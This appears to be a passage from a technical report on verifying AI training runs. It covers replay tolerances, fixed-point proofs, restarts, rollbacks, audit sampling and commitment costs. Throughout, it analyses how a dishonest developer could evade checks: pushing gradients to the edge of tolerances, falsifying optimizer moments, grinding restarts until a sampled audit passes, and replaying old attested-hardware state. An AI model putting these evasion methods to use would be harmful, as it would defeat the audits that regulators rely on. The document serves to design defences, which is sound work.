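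With this method, the auditor got exactly the same weights as the trainer for every pairing of three GPU types. The tests covered full training of an image network with 23 million weights and fine-tuning of GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log for GPT-2 took up 20 megabytes per step, even with batches of only eight short sequences, so 100,000 steps would need 2 terabytes. Almost all of the log was unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step.

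The log also lets a trainer who knows the auditor's GPU find the values that could round either way and choose the roundings it prefers. With 20 such values in a step, there are about a million possible results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, and that the resulting models differ less than models trained on the same data in different orders. The second argument is less reassuring if the trainer has committed to a data order, because that commitment already rules out the larger variation. The auditor should confirm that a value is close to halfway before following the log, and the trainer should commit to the log before learning which steps the auditor will check.

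Srivastava and colleagues' scheme hashes only the weights. This is enough for an auditor who reruns training from the beginning, which recomputes the optimizer state. A judge who reruns only the disputed step would also need a commitment to the optimizer state. The group leaves distributed training to future work. Two of its members later helped develop the emulator in *Hawkeye*, which needs no log.

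### Accepting small differences

*OVIG* instead accepts a replay that is close enough. After replaying an interval, a checker has slightly different weights from the recorded ones. It computes the gradient on the same batch at both sets of weights and compares the two gradients number by number. *OVIG* sets separate limits for the typical differences and the largest ones, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights.

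The limits come from honest runs on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. With limits set from the first 100 steps, the check wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps for any model. For practical use, the designers triple the limits. When they reused the tripled limits with other datasets and settings, the highest false-rejection rate was 1.1%. An audit fails if any sampled interval fails, so at that rate an audit of 25 intervals would reject about 24% of honest runs, assuming independent failures. Recalibrating for each new dataset therefore seems worthwhile.

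The check detected every attack in the tests. Some were shortcuts, such as leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients or secretly computing in lower precision. In a more sophisticated attack, the trainer knew the limits and pushed the gradient as far as they allowed towards a chosen wrong answer. This attack targeted the 100 correct predictions with the narrowest margins. In a 4-billion-weight language model, it changed 86% of them without a check and none under the *OVIG* limits, even with intervals of 2,000 steps.

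Comparing the overall distance between the two sets of weights worked much less well, especially over long intervals:

| Model | Attack success, 1-step intervals | 100-step intervals | 2,000-step intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, text classifier | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B, language model | 0% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152, image classifier | 60% | 100% | 100% |

However, *OVIG* explicitly excludes attacks on the optimizer state. This is a serious gap for joining segments, because the gradient at the end of an interval depends on the weights and not on the moments. A trainer could record the right weights with false moments and still pass the gradient comparison. The algorithm includes a consistency check on the optimizer state but does not define how close the values must be. The tests of reused limits used SGD without momentum, which has no moments to falsify.

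*TAO* (2025) sets tolerances for individual operations instead of whole intervals. It bases them on the floating-point standard and on measured errors, and a dispute ends with a check of one operation.

### How permitted errors add up

Suppose a checker replays single steps and accepts an error of 10⁻⁶ in each weight. Write S(t) for the recorded state and e(t) for the error:

S(t+1) = F(S(t)) + e(t), with every weight's error at most 10⁻⁶

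A dishonest trainer can use the whole allowance at every step and always push in the same direction. Each replay starts from the recorded state, which already contains the earlier errors, so it finds only the newest 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 steps the total is

10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.01

This is half the typical size of a starting weight in a GPT-style network. Honest errors of the same size with random signs would add up to only about √10,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001. (Both figures ignore the way later training enlarges or shrinks earlier errors.)

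How much this accumulation matters depends on how tight the limits are. In the *OVIG* attack on the language model, 100 steps of pushing within the limits moved the median target about 0.0014% of the way to the wrong answer. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, changing that answer would take about 7 million steps. So accumulation doesn't let this attack defeat that check, but a looser limit could be unsafe in a long training run.

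The same tolerance is far too loose for Adam's moments, which are much smaller than the weights. The representative values given earlier were m = 2 × 10⁻⁵ and v = 10⁻⁹. A permitted error of 10⁻⁶ in m at every step builds up to a constant offset of 10⁻⁵, half of m. Adding 10⁻⁶ to v just once makes it about a thousand times larger, which cuts the weight's updates to about a thirtieth of their normal size. Any tolerance for moments therefore has to be relative to their size, with separate limits for m and v.

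### Why boundaries should still match exactly

Rounding can justify tolerating small errors within a training step, but the state at the start of a segment should match the final state of the previous segment bit for bit. Between segments, an honest developer only saves the state and loads it again, which involves no arithmetic that could introduce rounding errors.

A tolerance at the boundary would also let the prover change the state slightly between segments without any replay checking the change. The verifier could no longer check the boundary by comparing two hashes, since hashes don't show whether the underlying states are close. The shared endpoints in *OVIG* already satisfy the stricter rule that the states match exactly.

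Requiring each step to start from exactly the state recorded at the end of the previous one doesn't prevent the accumulation described above, since the states in that example already match. The error allowed within each step also has to be small enough that the total stays acceptable over the whole run. A checker could also occasionally rerun a long stretch in one go, where a shift of 0.01 would stand out if differences between honest runs stayed near 0.0001. But honest runs on different GPUs also drift apart over a long stretch, so the gap between honest differences and a deliberate shift may be much smaller.

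### What fixed-point proofs establish

Most cryptographic proofs of training avoid rounding disputes by using fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. With a scale of 65,536, for example, 0.3 becomes 19,661. Adding whole numbers gives the same sum in any order, provided they stay within range. Products must still be rounded to return to the agreed scale, but the specification can state the rounding rule and the proof can show that it was followed.

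Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that such a proof verifies a different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. Suppose a developer trains in floating point and converts the states at steps 1,000 and 2,000 to fixed point. A fixed-point calculation from the first state will end close to the second, but almost never exactly on it. The developer then has two options for the next segment:

- Start from the converted GPU state. The two sides of the boundary don't match, so the verifier has to reject the chain or tolerate a gap.
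- Start from the fixed-point result. The chain is exact, but it leads to a different model from the one the GPUs trained.

The second option is sound if the developer releases the fixed-point model. If the developer releases the GPU model instead, the proof shows only that the declared procedure, run in fixed-point arithmetic, produces a different model. Even if the two models have similar accuracy, they may behave differently on some inputs, such as a backdoor's trigger.

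At a fixed-point scale of 65,536, the smallest positive number is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so a second-moment estimate v of 10⁻⁹ becomes zero and Adam's division no longer works properly. The moments need finer scales than the weights, and the specification has to state those scales.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would instead prove the floating-point operations themselves, at about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition. Their specification includes the order of addition and the type of GPU, and each GPU type currently needs its own hand-built version of the proof circuit. They note that training with 8-bit integers and 32-bit sums would make the GPU's own results independent of the order of addition, but that no frontier model uses this for all of its pre-training.

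## Restarts after hardware failure and deliberate rollbacks

Large training runs stop every few hours, and after each stop the developer reloads a saved state and repeats some steps. Restarting can't make a false step pass if every step has a proof. But if the verifier checks only a sample of steps, a prover who can restart freely can throw away the attempts in which the verifier finds a false step. A sampled audit therefore needs a log of restarts as well as a chain of boundary records.

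### How often large runs stop

The usual reference is Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3. As *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarises it, the run used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, 78% of them from hardware failures. Newer runs stop about as often:

| Run | GPUs | Interruptions | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 hours |
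| Later Meta report | 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | About 2.6 hours |
| Beam | 6,144 | 103 recoveries in 21.9 days | 5.1 hours |

The second row comes from *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) and assumes eight GPUs per server. On the same assumption, Llama 3 had 3.8 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, so each server seems to have become more reliable while the clusters grew. The third row comes from *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model with 501 billion weights. That run spent 77% of its time on useful steps, compared with 95–97% for the Meta run on a similar measure.

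*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) models the time between failures as inversely proportional to the number of chips. By that rule, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs with Llama 3's per-GPU failure rate would stop every half hour.

Stops are less frequent when counted in steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open language models, lists 33 interruptions over the 57,000 steps of the largest model's mid-training (a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning). If interruptions occurred at random and each segment were 1,000 steps long, a bit under half of the segments would contain one.

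### One failure, step by step

Suppose a developer publishes a boundary record every 1,000 steps and saves a local checkpoint every 250, the interval used for the K2-Horizon models. A machine fails during step 2,611.

1. The last boundary record is the one for step 2,000. The latest local checkpoint holds the state after step 2,500.
2. The other machines wait for the failed one until the monitoring software notices. The results of steps 2,501 to 2,610 were only in memory, so the developer loses them.
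3. The developer replaces the machine, and all the processes rebuild their communication links. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites 1,000 seconds for this with 2,048 GPUs.
4. Each process loads its part of the checkpoint, which takes tens of seconds.
5. The run repeats steps 2,501 to 2,610.
6. Training continues to step 3,000, and the developer publishes the next boundary record.

In the Beam run, the median time from a failure to the first resumed step was 9.7 minutes. The chain now has 1,000 steps between its two latest records, but the cluster completed 1,110.

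### Exact resumption

If the checkpoint is complete and the program is deterministic, the repeated steps give the same bits, so the state at step 3,000 is what it would have been without the failure. With a full proof of the segment, the chain doesn't have to record the restart, and the verifier can conclude exactly as much as for an uninterrupted run.

Some designs record every step, so the records for steps 2,501 to 2,610 may already be public. If training resumes exactly, it reproduces the original training states, and the developer can compare them with those records with almost no extra work before continuing. A mismatch means the checkpoint left something out, the program isn't deterministic or a machine made an error.

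A developer shouldn't log a change of procedure as a restart. The largest K2-Horizon model, for example, began its second phase of pre-training from the weights alone, with fresh optimizer state, a new data mixture and a renewed warm-up. The developer should declare that phase as a new stage in the chain, because calling it a restart would hide the reset.

### Local checkpoints that the chain never committed

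In the example, the run resumed from the checkpoint at step 2,500, where the chain has no boundary record. If the prover edits the optimizer moments in that checkpoint before loading it, a full proof from step 2,000 to step 3,000 is impossible, because correct training from the record at step 2,000 doesn't lead to the record at step 3,000. Replaying the whole segment would also reveal the edit.

As with the swapped moments described earlier, an audit that replays single steps can miss an edit made at a restart unless the verifier also compares the states before and after the restart. If the design has no per-step records, the developer should hash each local checkpoint when saving it, publish the hash, and treat the checkpoint as an extra segment boundary if the run resumes from it.

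*Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a run whose checkpoint at step 3,009 was unreadable because one of its parts was saved incorrectly. The next stage, supervised training on questions and answers, therefore started from the checkpoint at step 2,909, and the logs of the two stages overlap by 100 steps. If the developer had already published a record for step 3,009, that record would commit to a state that nobody could produce. The developer should record step 2,909 in the chain as the starting point of the new stage and mark the record for step 3,009 as a dead end.

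A verifier could then confirm where the new stage began, but not that the file was damaged. A developer who wanted to drop the last 100 steps could make the same claim. Reading each checkpoint back and checking its hash before publishing the record would make honest claims of damage rare.

### Resuming on fewer machines

Developers can't always resume on the same hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of a 256-GPU system in which it fixed 73%. When a restart doesn't fix the failure, the developer needs a spare machine or has to continue with fewer machines.

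Suppose a batch has 512 sequences and 64 groups of GPUs each process eight of them. If the run restarts with 32 groups, each processes 16. The program then adds the gradients in a different order, which changes the rounding. If each group reads its own part of the dataset, later batches may also contain different sequences, unless the data cursor records one global position.

The change can go beyond rounding even when the batch is the same. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with expert routing and an extra loss term that penalises uneven use of the experts. This term dropped noticeably when the run moved to another cluster with half as many groups. The program processed each batch in small pieces and kept a running average of expert use across the pieces that each group handled. With fewer groups, each group handled more pieces, so its average came closer to the true distribution.

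The split matters because measuring balance within each piece can give a different loss, and therefore different gradients, than measuring it across pieces. For example, if one piece sends all its tokens to expert A and the next sends all its tokens to expert B, each piece is completely unbalanced when measured alone, but the two are perfectly balanced when measured together.

Some systems keep training while machines are missing. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* divides the work between several loosely connected learners, so that the rest can continue when one fails. Its experiments reduce the batch size to simulate the loss of hardware. A chain for such a run has to record the batch used at every step, because the specification alone no longer determines that batch.

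The simplest way to handle a change of layout is to end the segment early. In the example, the developer would publish a record for step 2,500 and an amendment with the new number of groups, order of addition and split of the batch. One proof then covers steps 2,001 to 2,500 under the old layout, and another covers steps 2,501 to 3,000 under the new one. The verifier can conclude that each part followed its declared layout, but not that a machine failed. Listing the permitted layouts in the original specification would leave the prover fewer options.

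### Silent hardware corruption

Some faulty chips return wrong values without stopping the run. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to such errors, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

The true number may be much higher. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size has 100 to 1,000 silent errors. If that is roughly right, most of these errors caused no interruption that anyone traced to corruption.

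In Meta's 32,000-GPU run, engineers traced 37 interruptions with numerical errors or silent corruption to seven servers. Individual investigations to find the faulty machine took from several hours to several days. ByteDance's monitoring system looks for fivefold jumps in the loss or gradient, but *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that the fault has already corrupted training by the time such a jump appears.

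An honest developer who finds a corrupted step can't prove it, because the recorded result is wrong. There are two ways to continue:

- **Go back.** The developer returns to the last state that replays correctly and trains again from there. The chain logs the return, and the verifier can conclude that the final model contains no trace of the error.
- **Declare the error.** The developer keeps the run and publishes an exception with the state before the step, the correct result and the result the run actually used. The verifier learns where the error happened and how large it was, but not whether it was an accident.

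Exceptions are risky because a prover could pass off a deliberate change as a hardware error. Accidental errors should look random or follow known fault patterns, such as a failing row of memory, but nobody has a reliable test based on this yet. Rolling back is therefore the better default if the developer finds errors early. If the proofs run five segments behind training, the developer loses at most about 5,000 steps to an error, which is close to the deepest rollback of the largest K2-Horizon model.

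### Rolling back on purpose

Developers also roll back runs when the hardware is working. Large runs sometimes have loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss. *COPUS* reports that the developers of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, saw about 20 of them. They returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that triggered it. The developers of OPT, Meta's earlier language model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

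*K2-Horizon* gives unusually detailed figures. The table counts a return as a rollback if it went back more than the 250 steps between checkpoints.

| Weights in the model | Pre-training steps | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 13 | 2,747 |
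| 36 billion | 1,100,000 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion | 450,000 | 40 | 4,217 |

For the largest model, 35 of the 40 rollbacks followed a spike. In the first phase of its pre-training, 69% of spikes occurred on branches that the developers later abandoned, so those spikes are not part of the final model's training history.

One of these rollbacks shows what a chain would have to record. The loss began to climb at step 84,114, rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, and was still high when the developers stopped the branch at step 84,547. They resumed from the checkpoint at step 82,000, and the second attempt had no spike. With a boundary every 1,000 steps, the records for steps 83,000 and 84,000 would already have been public. The log could continue like this:

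| Entry | Follows | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Step 82,000 | Step 81,000 | Training state |
| Step 83,000, first attempt | Step 82,000 | Training state, later abandoned |
| Step 84,000, first attempt | Step 83,000, first attempt | Training state, later abandoned |
| Rollback | Step 84,000, first attempt | The state from step 82,000 again, the last step reached (84,547), the reason and any skipped items |
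| Step 83,000, second attempt | Rollback | Training state |

This log keeps every entry, and each entry has exactly one successor. The proof for the second attempt starts from the state in the rollback entry. The verifier compares that state with the earlier record for step 82,000, and the two may differ only in the data cursor, by the skipped items. The check that a run used every item once then needs a factor for each skipped item, just as a run that stops partway through an epoch needs the list of unused items described earlier.

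The verifier can conclude from such a log that the final model trained on everything in the declared order except the listed items, but not that skipping them was necessary. A prover could leave out safety examples that a regulator requires by claiming that they caused a spike. The specification could limit the number of skipped items, forbid skipping required ones, or move skipped batches to the end of the epoch.

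Evidence on whether skipping batches helps is mixed. The first two spikes in the Mellum2 run came from unusual data, such as sequences that repeated one token throughout. But *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested a rule that skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from the recent average and also restored an earlier optimizer state, and the spikes came back later. The paper attributes them to instability in the weights and optimizer state rather than to single batches, so a verifier has little reason to accept a skipped batch as unavoidable.

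Some rollbacks can follow a fixed rule. The monitor for the largest K2-Horizon model checked the loss every 30 minutes. If ten consecutive steps all had a loss above 0.97 and at least one exceeded 1.2, it triggered a restart from the last checkpoint before the first of those steps. A developer could put this rule in the specification and commit to the losses, and a verifier could then check each automatic restart. The developer would need dated amendments to change the thresholds as the loss falls, and to cover deeper rollbacks like those the K2-Horizon engineers ordered themselves.

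Exact replay makes spikes harder to escape. The developers resumed the largest K2-Horizon model ten times near step 199,540. Of the six attempts that got that far, five spiked within the same five steps and one didn't. Bit-exact replays from the same checkpoint would all have behaved alike, so the attempts evidently differed in some detail, perhaps the order of additions. A deterministic program would have reproduced the spike on every restart, and the developers would have had to change something openly to avoid it.

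### Restarting until the audit passes

Suppose a prover alters 100 steps of a run, and the verifier checks each step with a probability of 1%. The chance that the verifier checks none of the altered steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

Now suppose the prover can make five attempts in secret, learns after each one which steps the verifier would check, and publishes only an attempt that passes. The chance that at least one passes is

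1 − (1 − 0.37)⁵ = 0.90

If the altered steps are all in one segment, the prover can reload the state at the start of that segment and repeat only those steps, so it doesn't need five complete training runs.

If the prover learns right after each step whether the verifier will check it, cheating takes even less work. In Liu and Sharma's scheme, a program on the developer's machines decides this as soon as it records the step. A prover who could reload the previous state would alter a step, see whether the program selects it for checking, and reload and try again if it does. Altering 100 steps would take about one extra attempt in total.

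Liu and Sharma rule this out by assuming that the verifier registers one attempt for each nonce, a one-time number that identifies the run, and rejects the run if the developer aborts it. They add that grinding would be impractical because, at a 1% checking rate, it would take about 100 complete training runs to get one that passes. That figure is right if the developer alters about 458 steps, but with 100 altered steps the average is 2.7 runs.

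Full proofs of every step prevent this kind of cheating, but a prover can still choose among correct continuations. The developers of the largest K2-Horizon model resumed it from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times to try to get past a spike. A prover could restart the same way to pick a continuation with some preferred property. If forty continuations varied at random, the best would on average be about 2.2 standard deviations better than a typical one. The effect on the model would probably be small if the continuations lasted a few hundred steps and larger if they were long.

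### What should count as an abort

Liu and Sharma's rule makes no exception for hardware failures. They tested their system on two GPUs, where failures are rare. If every crash counted as an abort, almost no large run would pass. At Llama 3's rate of 7.8 interruptions a day, the chance of getting through one day without an interruption is about 1 in 2,300.

A lost connection need not count as a restart. In the public leaderboard, the developer's machines send each record to the verifier during training, and the verifier can save its progress if the connection drops. A crash of the training program is harder to handle because it breaks the continuity in memory that the soundness proof assumes.

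Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have a narrower rule that fits the failure rates much better. In the variant of their protocol that audits a run in windows, events happen in this order:

1. Before the window starts, the auditor commits to a secret seed, or both sides agree on a future beacon value.
2. The developer trains through the window and publishes its commitments.
3. A signed or timestamped certificate freezes the window.
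4. The auditor reveals the seed, which determines the steps to check.
5. The developer delivers the proofs before a deadline.

If the developer aborts after step 4, misses the deadline or can't open a selected value, the audit fails. The auditor never draws a new sample. A crash during step 2 doesn't fail the audit, because nobody yet knows which steps the auditor will check and the developer learns nothing by starting again.

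If hardware fails between the reveal and the deadline and destroys the stored state for a selected step, the developer can reload the state from the last boundary before that step and train forward to it again. This works only if the replay is exact and the boundary record covers everything the replay needs. It seems reasonable to allow time for one such replay before the deadline and to require a copy of the boundary state on separate storage.

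### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish each boundary before its challenge is known | Replacing a segment because the verifier picked an altered step | Choosing among private continuations before publishing |
| Allow one successor per record | Showing different histories to different verifiers | Attempts that the developer never publishes |
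| Log restarts and set a budget | An unlimited number of published attempts | Unlogged attempts on other machines |
| Use seeds that a restart can't change | New dropout masks or data orders after each restart | Differences from rounding or machine layout |

Publishing the record before the sample is drawn is the most important remedy, because secret attempts then can't help the prover escape the sample. The prover in the example still has a 37% chance of escaping, but it must choose its attempt before the draw. Each frozen record must also have only one draw. If a restart or delay produced a new one, the prover could wait for a convenient draw.

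The one-successor rule works only if someone other than the developer keeps the log, such as the verifier or a group of independent servers. Otherwise the developer could send one branch to a regulator and another to a customer. As the rollback example showed, the rule allows a rollback as long as the log records it.

A rollback budget is hard to set. The K2-Horizon models with 0.9, 3.7, 32 and 36 billion weights needed at most 1.2 rollbacks per 100,000 steps. A developer relying on that rate would have allowed the largest model five or six rollbacks, but it needed 40. A budget of 40 rollbacks allows 41 attempts. In the example above, at least one of those attempts will almost certainly pass if abandoned attempts are not audited. To keep the prover's overall chance of passing at 1%, the verifier would have to check about 8% of the steps instead of 1%.

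It is better to audit abandoned branches too. If the developer must answer every challenge to a published record, including those on abandoned branches, restarting after a bad draw doesn't help. The developer's chance stays at 37% or less, however many rollbacks the budget allows. The developer must keep an abandoned branch's data until its audit is over, but this is a fairly small burden if the verifier audits each window soon after it closes.

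Fixed seeds remove most of the random variation between attempts. The program should compute random values from the master seed and the step number, never from the time, the process number or the number of restarts. Removing all the variation also requires exact arithmetic, since rounding differences alone can make two continuations diverge.

Network taps can help check the restart log. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose comparing the number of communication rounds on the network with the number of declared steps. An honest run with restarts would fail that comparison because the network also carries traffic from the lost steps. In the step-by-step example, the tap would count 1,110 steps against 1,000 in the chain, so the log has to account for the other 110. If the developer had secretly tried another continuation of 500 steps on the same cluster, the tap's count would exceed the combined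 total from the chain and the log by 500.

The same correction matters for rules that limit total computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues carry a running total of the computation from one step proof to the next. That total covers only the final chain, so it omits repeated steps and abandoned branches. A regulator who wants to limit all the computation used, not just the part that produced the final weights, has to add the logged losses to that total.

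### Old saved states in secure hardware

Attested hardware can enforce the one-successor rule only if it keeps a record of what it has signed. The protected memory of a chip usually loses its contents when the power goes off, so the program inside saves its state to an ordinary disk, encrypted and authenticated with a key that only the chip holds. The developer can't read or change the file but can keep an old copy and supply it after a restart, and the chip will accept it because it is genuine.

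Suppose the protected program may sign only one successor to the record for step 2,000. The developer copies the saved file, trains one continuation and gets a signature for it. The developer then cuts the power, restores the old copy and trains a second continuation. The restored file has no record of the first signature, so the program signs the second continuation too, and both signatures are valid.

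The standard answer is a monotonic counter, a number in protected permanent memory that can go up but never down. Suppose the counter is at 7. To sign a new record, the program does the following:

1. It writes a new state file that contains the number 8, and keeps the old file that contains 7.
2. It raises the counter to 8.
3. Only then does it release the signature.

After a restart, the program accepts only a file whose number equals the counter. If the power fails before the second step, the old file still works and the program has not released any signature. If the power fails after that step, only the new file works.

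With this version, the developer could still cut the power between the first and second steps several times and collect several files numbered 8, each for a different continuation. Once the counter reaches 8, the program would accept any of them. The program should therefore store a hash of the latest file together with the counter and update both in a single operation.

The program can deliberately roll back without lowering the counter. It can load the old training state as part of a new file with a higher number and sign a rollback entry at the same time.

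Counters inside the training machines are a poor fit for large runs because those machines can fail, and a replacement machine's counter has no connection to the run. The counters also rely on permanent memory, which is slow and wears out, so updating one at every step may be impractical. It is simpler to keep the latest record number and hash outside the cluster, in the same log that enforces the one-successor rule.

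Liu and Sharma's system can work this way when the developer sends the records to the verifier during training. If a developer could copy the signing program's whole memory and restore it, they would also restore a key that the program had already used and discarded. A verifier who receives the records live would notice a second record for the same step. Liu and Sharma mention that developers could store the records on a local disk instead, but then nobody outside would see the first version.

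## What committing the whole state costs

Committing to the optimizer state as well as the weights makes each saved state up to three times as large, but in a large run the extra storage and hashing are small next to the training. Proving the steps between boundaries adds far more work, taking roughly a thousand times as long as running them, or more.

### How much there is to commit

A model with 405 billion weights, the size of the largest Llama 3 model, takes up 810 gigabytes when released at two bytes per weight. During training, the program usually keeps a four-byte master copy of each weight, and AdamW adds two four-byte moments, for a total of 12 bytes per weight, or 4.86 terabytes.

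| Training method | What the program stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | Weights | 1.62 TB |
| SGD with momentum | Weights and one running sum | 3.24 TB |
| Muon | Weights and one momentum value each | Slightly over 3.24 TB |
| 8-bit Adam | Weights and two one-byte moments | About 2.43 TB |
| AdamW | Weights and two four-byte moments | 4.86 TB |
| LoRA with AdamW, 600 million added weights | Added weights and their moments | 7.2 GB, plus 810 GB of frozen weights stored once |

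Muon stores a little more state than SGD with momentum because AdamW handles some of the weights. 8-bit Adam also stores some scaling constants. If the developer releases averaged weights, the running average adds another 1.62 terabytes. Most other items in the boundary record are tiny by comparison.

### Storing the states

Developers of large runs already save the complete state every few hundred steps so that they can restart after a failure. Boundaries therefore mostly require them to keep some of those copies for longer. With a boundary every 1,000 steps, a run of 100,000 steps produces 100 AdamW states, or 486 terabytes. If the provers work five segments behind training and the developer deletes each state once it is no longer needed, the developer has to store about six states at a time, or 29 terabytes.

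Keeping the state after every step would take a thousand times as much storage, or 486 petabytes. *OVIG* calculates the same trade-off for a million steps of fine-tuning on 24.9 million weights. Keeping every state would take 90.60 tebibytes, while keeping one every 2,000 steps takes 46.48 gibibytes, which is 1,996 times less. These figures are for plain SGD. AdamW would triple both, so the sparse version would take about 139 gibibytes.

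But sparse states weaken this kind of audit because the committee replays whole intervals. A provider who cheats in only one interval of 2,000 steps escapes a 5% audit 95% of the time. If the committee sampled 5% of individual steps instead, it would almost certainly catch at least one of the 2,000 false steps. *OVIG* compensates with a deposit that the provider loses if caught, about $490 when the committee audits 5% of intervals and $2,440 when it audits 1%. A deposit might deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but I doubt it would deter a developer with a strategic reason to cheat.

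A developer could also hash the state at every step but store only every thousandth one. To open a selected step, the developer retrains from the nearest earlier stored state, which works only if replay is exact. This saves storage but adds considerable computation, since opening 100 randomly chosen steps in a 100,000-step run would require retraining about 37,000 steps.

### Hashing during training

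The overhead figures for *OVIG* imply that an ordinary training step took about 0.12 seconds and that hashing a state to commit to it took about 0.6 seconds. Committing at every step would therefore take five times as long as the training itself, but committing every 2,000 steps adds only about 0.3% to the training time. With that spacing, the total overhead is 14.3% if the committee audits 5% of intervals and 3.1% if it audits 1%. Nearly all of this overhead comes from the committee replaying the intervals it audits.

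Hashing 4.86 terabytes at that speed, about 165 megabytes per second, would take about eight hours on one machine, but the work divides well between machines. If the state is split equally across 16,384 GPUs, the number in the Llama 3 run, each share is about 300 megabytes and takes 1.8 seconds to hash at the same speed. Doing this once every 1,000 steps adds negligible time, even if training stops during the hashing.

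Liu and Sharma use their sketches and fingerprints to avoid a full hash at every step. In their tests on a model with 2 billion weights, shared between two H100 GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times the normal time and 1.11 times the normal memory, including replaying 1% of the steps.

Memory is a problem for them because a replay needs the state from before the step. By their count, ordinary AdamW training holds four numbers per weight: the weight, its update and two moments. Keeping the old weight and moments as well would make seven. Their program instead recovers the old weights by subtracting the update from the new ones, and copies the old moments to the host computer's memory while the GPUs continue working. It waits for the copy to finish only if it selects that step for replay. Subtraction can leave small rounding differences, so a scheme that requires identical bits would have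 to keep the old weights too.

Most of the copying happens while the GPUs are communicating with each other. A run on a single GPU has no such communication, so its overhead could well be higher.

### How often to copy the state

Liu and Sharma also describe a version that copies the state only every N steps. When the program selects a step for checking, it replays training from the last copy up to that step. Each copy has to include the weights, because subtracting the latest update recovers the weights from only one step earlier.

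Let γ be the time one copy takes, ε the time to replay one step, p the probability of checking a step, and r = 1/N the number of copies per step. Copying adds γr to the average step. A selected step comes on average (N − 1)/2 steps after the last copy, so reaching it adds ½εp(N − 1). The total is

g(r) = γr + ½εp(1/r − 1)

Copying more often raises the first term and lowers the second. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

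γ − εp/(2r²) = 0, so r = √(εp/2γ) and N = √(2γ/εp)

If a copy takes as long as a step and the program checks 1% of steps, N is √200, or about 14. The table gives other cases. The extra time excludes replaying the selected step itself, which takes the same time at any spacing.

| Copy time, relative to one step | Share of steps checked | Best spacing | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.5 steps | 4% |
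| 1 | 1% | 14 steps | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 45 steps | 44% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 45 steps | 4% |
| 1 | 5% | 6.3 steps | 29% |

The spacing between copies doesn't need to be exact. In the second row, copying every 28 steps instead of every 14 raises the extra time only from 14% to 17%.

The paper prints a slightly different solution, r = √(εp/(2γ + εp)), which would minimise a cost with an extra term of ½εpr that isn't in the formula. In the second row, the correct solution gives a copy every 14.14 steps and the printed one every 14.18, so the error makes no practical difference. It matters more when copying is fast. If a copy takes 0.5% as long as a step, the correct solution is to copy at every step, while the printed one gives a copy every 1.4 steps.

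Large clusters may well be in that range. At 25 gigabytes per second, a GPU can copy its 300-megabyte share of the 405-billion-weight model's state to host memory in 12 milliseconds. If a step takes five seconds, copying at every step is best.

This assumes the check happens immediately, so the program can overwrite old copies. If an auditor selects steps only after a window of 10,000 steps has closed, saving a copy every 14 steps means storing 714 copies, or 3.5 petabytes. Storage then limits how closely the copies can be spaced well before copying time does.

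### Proving the steps

Proving times are much longer, and the systems with the best measurements mostly leave out optimizer state. For Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, the table uses the later figures that Liang and colleagues quote. Liao and colleagues' system, introduced as zkLoRA, is now called VeriLoRA. Xia and colleagues list the figures for Akgül and colleagues' fine-tuning protocol.

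| System | Model | Proving one step | Making commitments | Optimizer state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Image network, 10 million weights | 882 s | 218 s | None |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 3 billion weights | 122 s | 156 s | None |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 13 billion weights | 249 s | 554 s | None |
| Akgül and colleagues | Language model, size not reported | 17–31 s | Not reported separately | AdamW moments |

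The rows aren't directly comparable. Kaizen trains every weight of a convolutional network, which reuses each weight at many positions in an image, while the other two systems train only small added matrices. Akgül and colleagues used two to four GPUs. Still, their figures suggest that the AdamW equations don't take up most of the proving time in LoRA fine-tuning.

For VeriLoRA, making the commitments took longer than making the proof, and Liao and colleagues attribute that time to intermediate values, which change at every step. On the larger model, the two together take about 13 minutes per step. The frozen weights take a steadier amount of time, and less of it for long inputs. When Xia and colleagues raised the input length from 64 to 2,048 tokens on a 7-billion-weight model, the time to open the commitments to the frozen weights stayed near 11.5 seconds, while the time for the intermediate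 values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Adding moments for LoRA's small matrices should therefore add little time.

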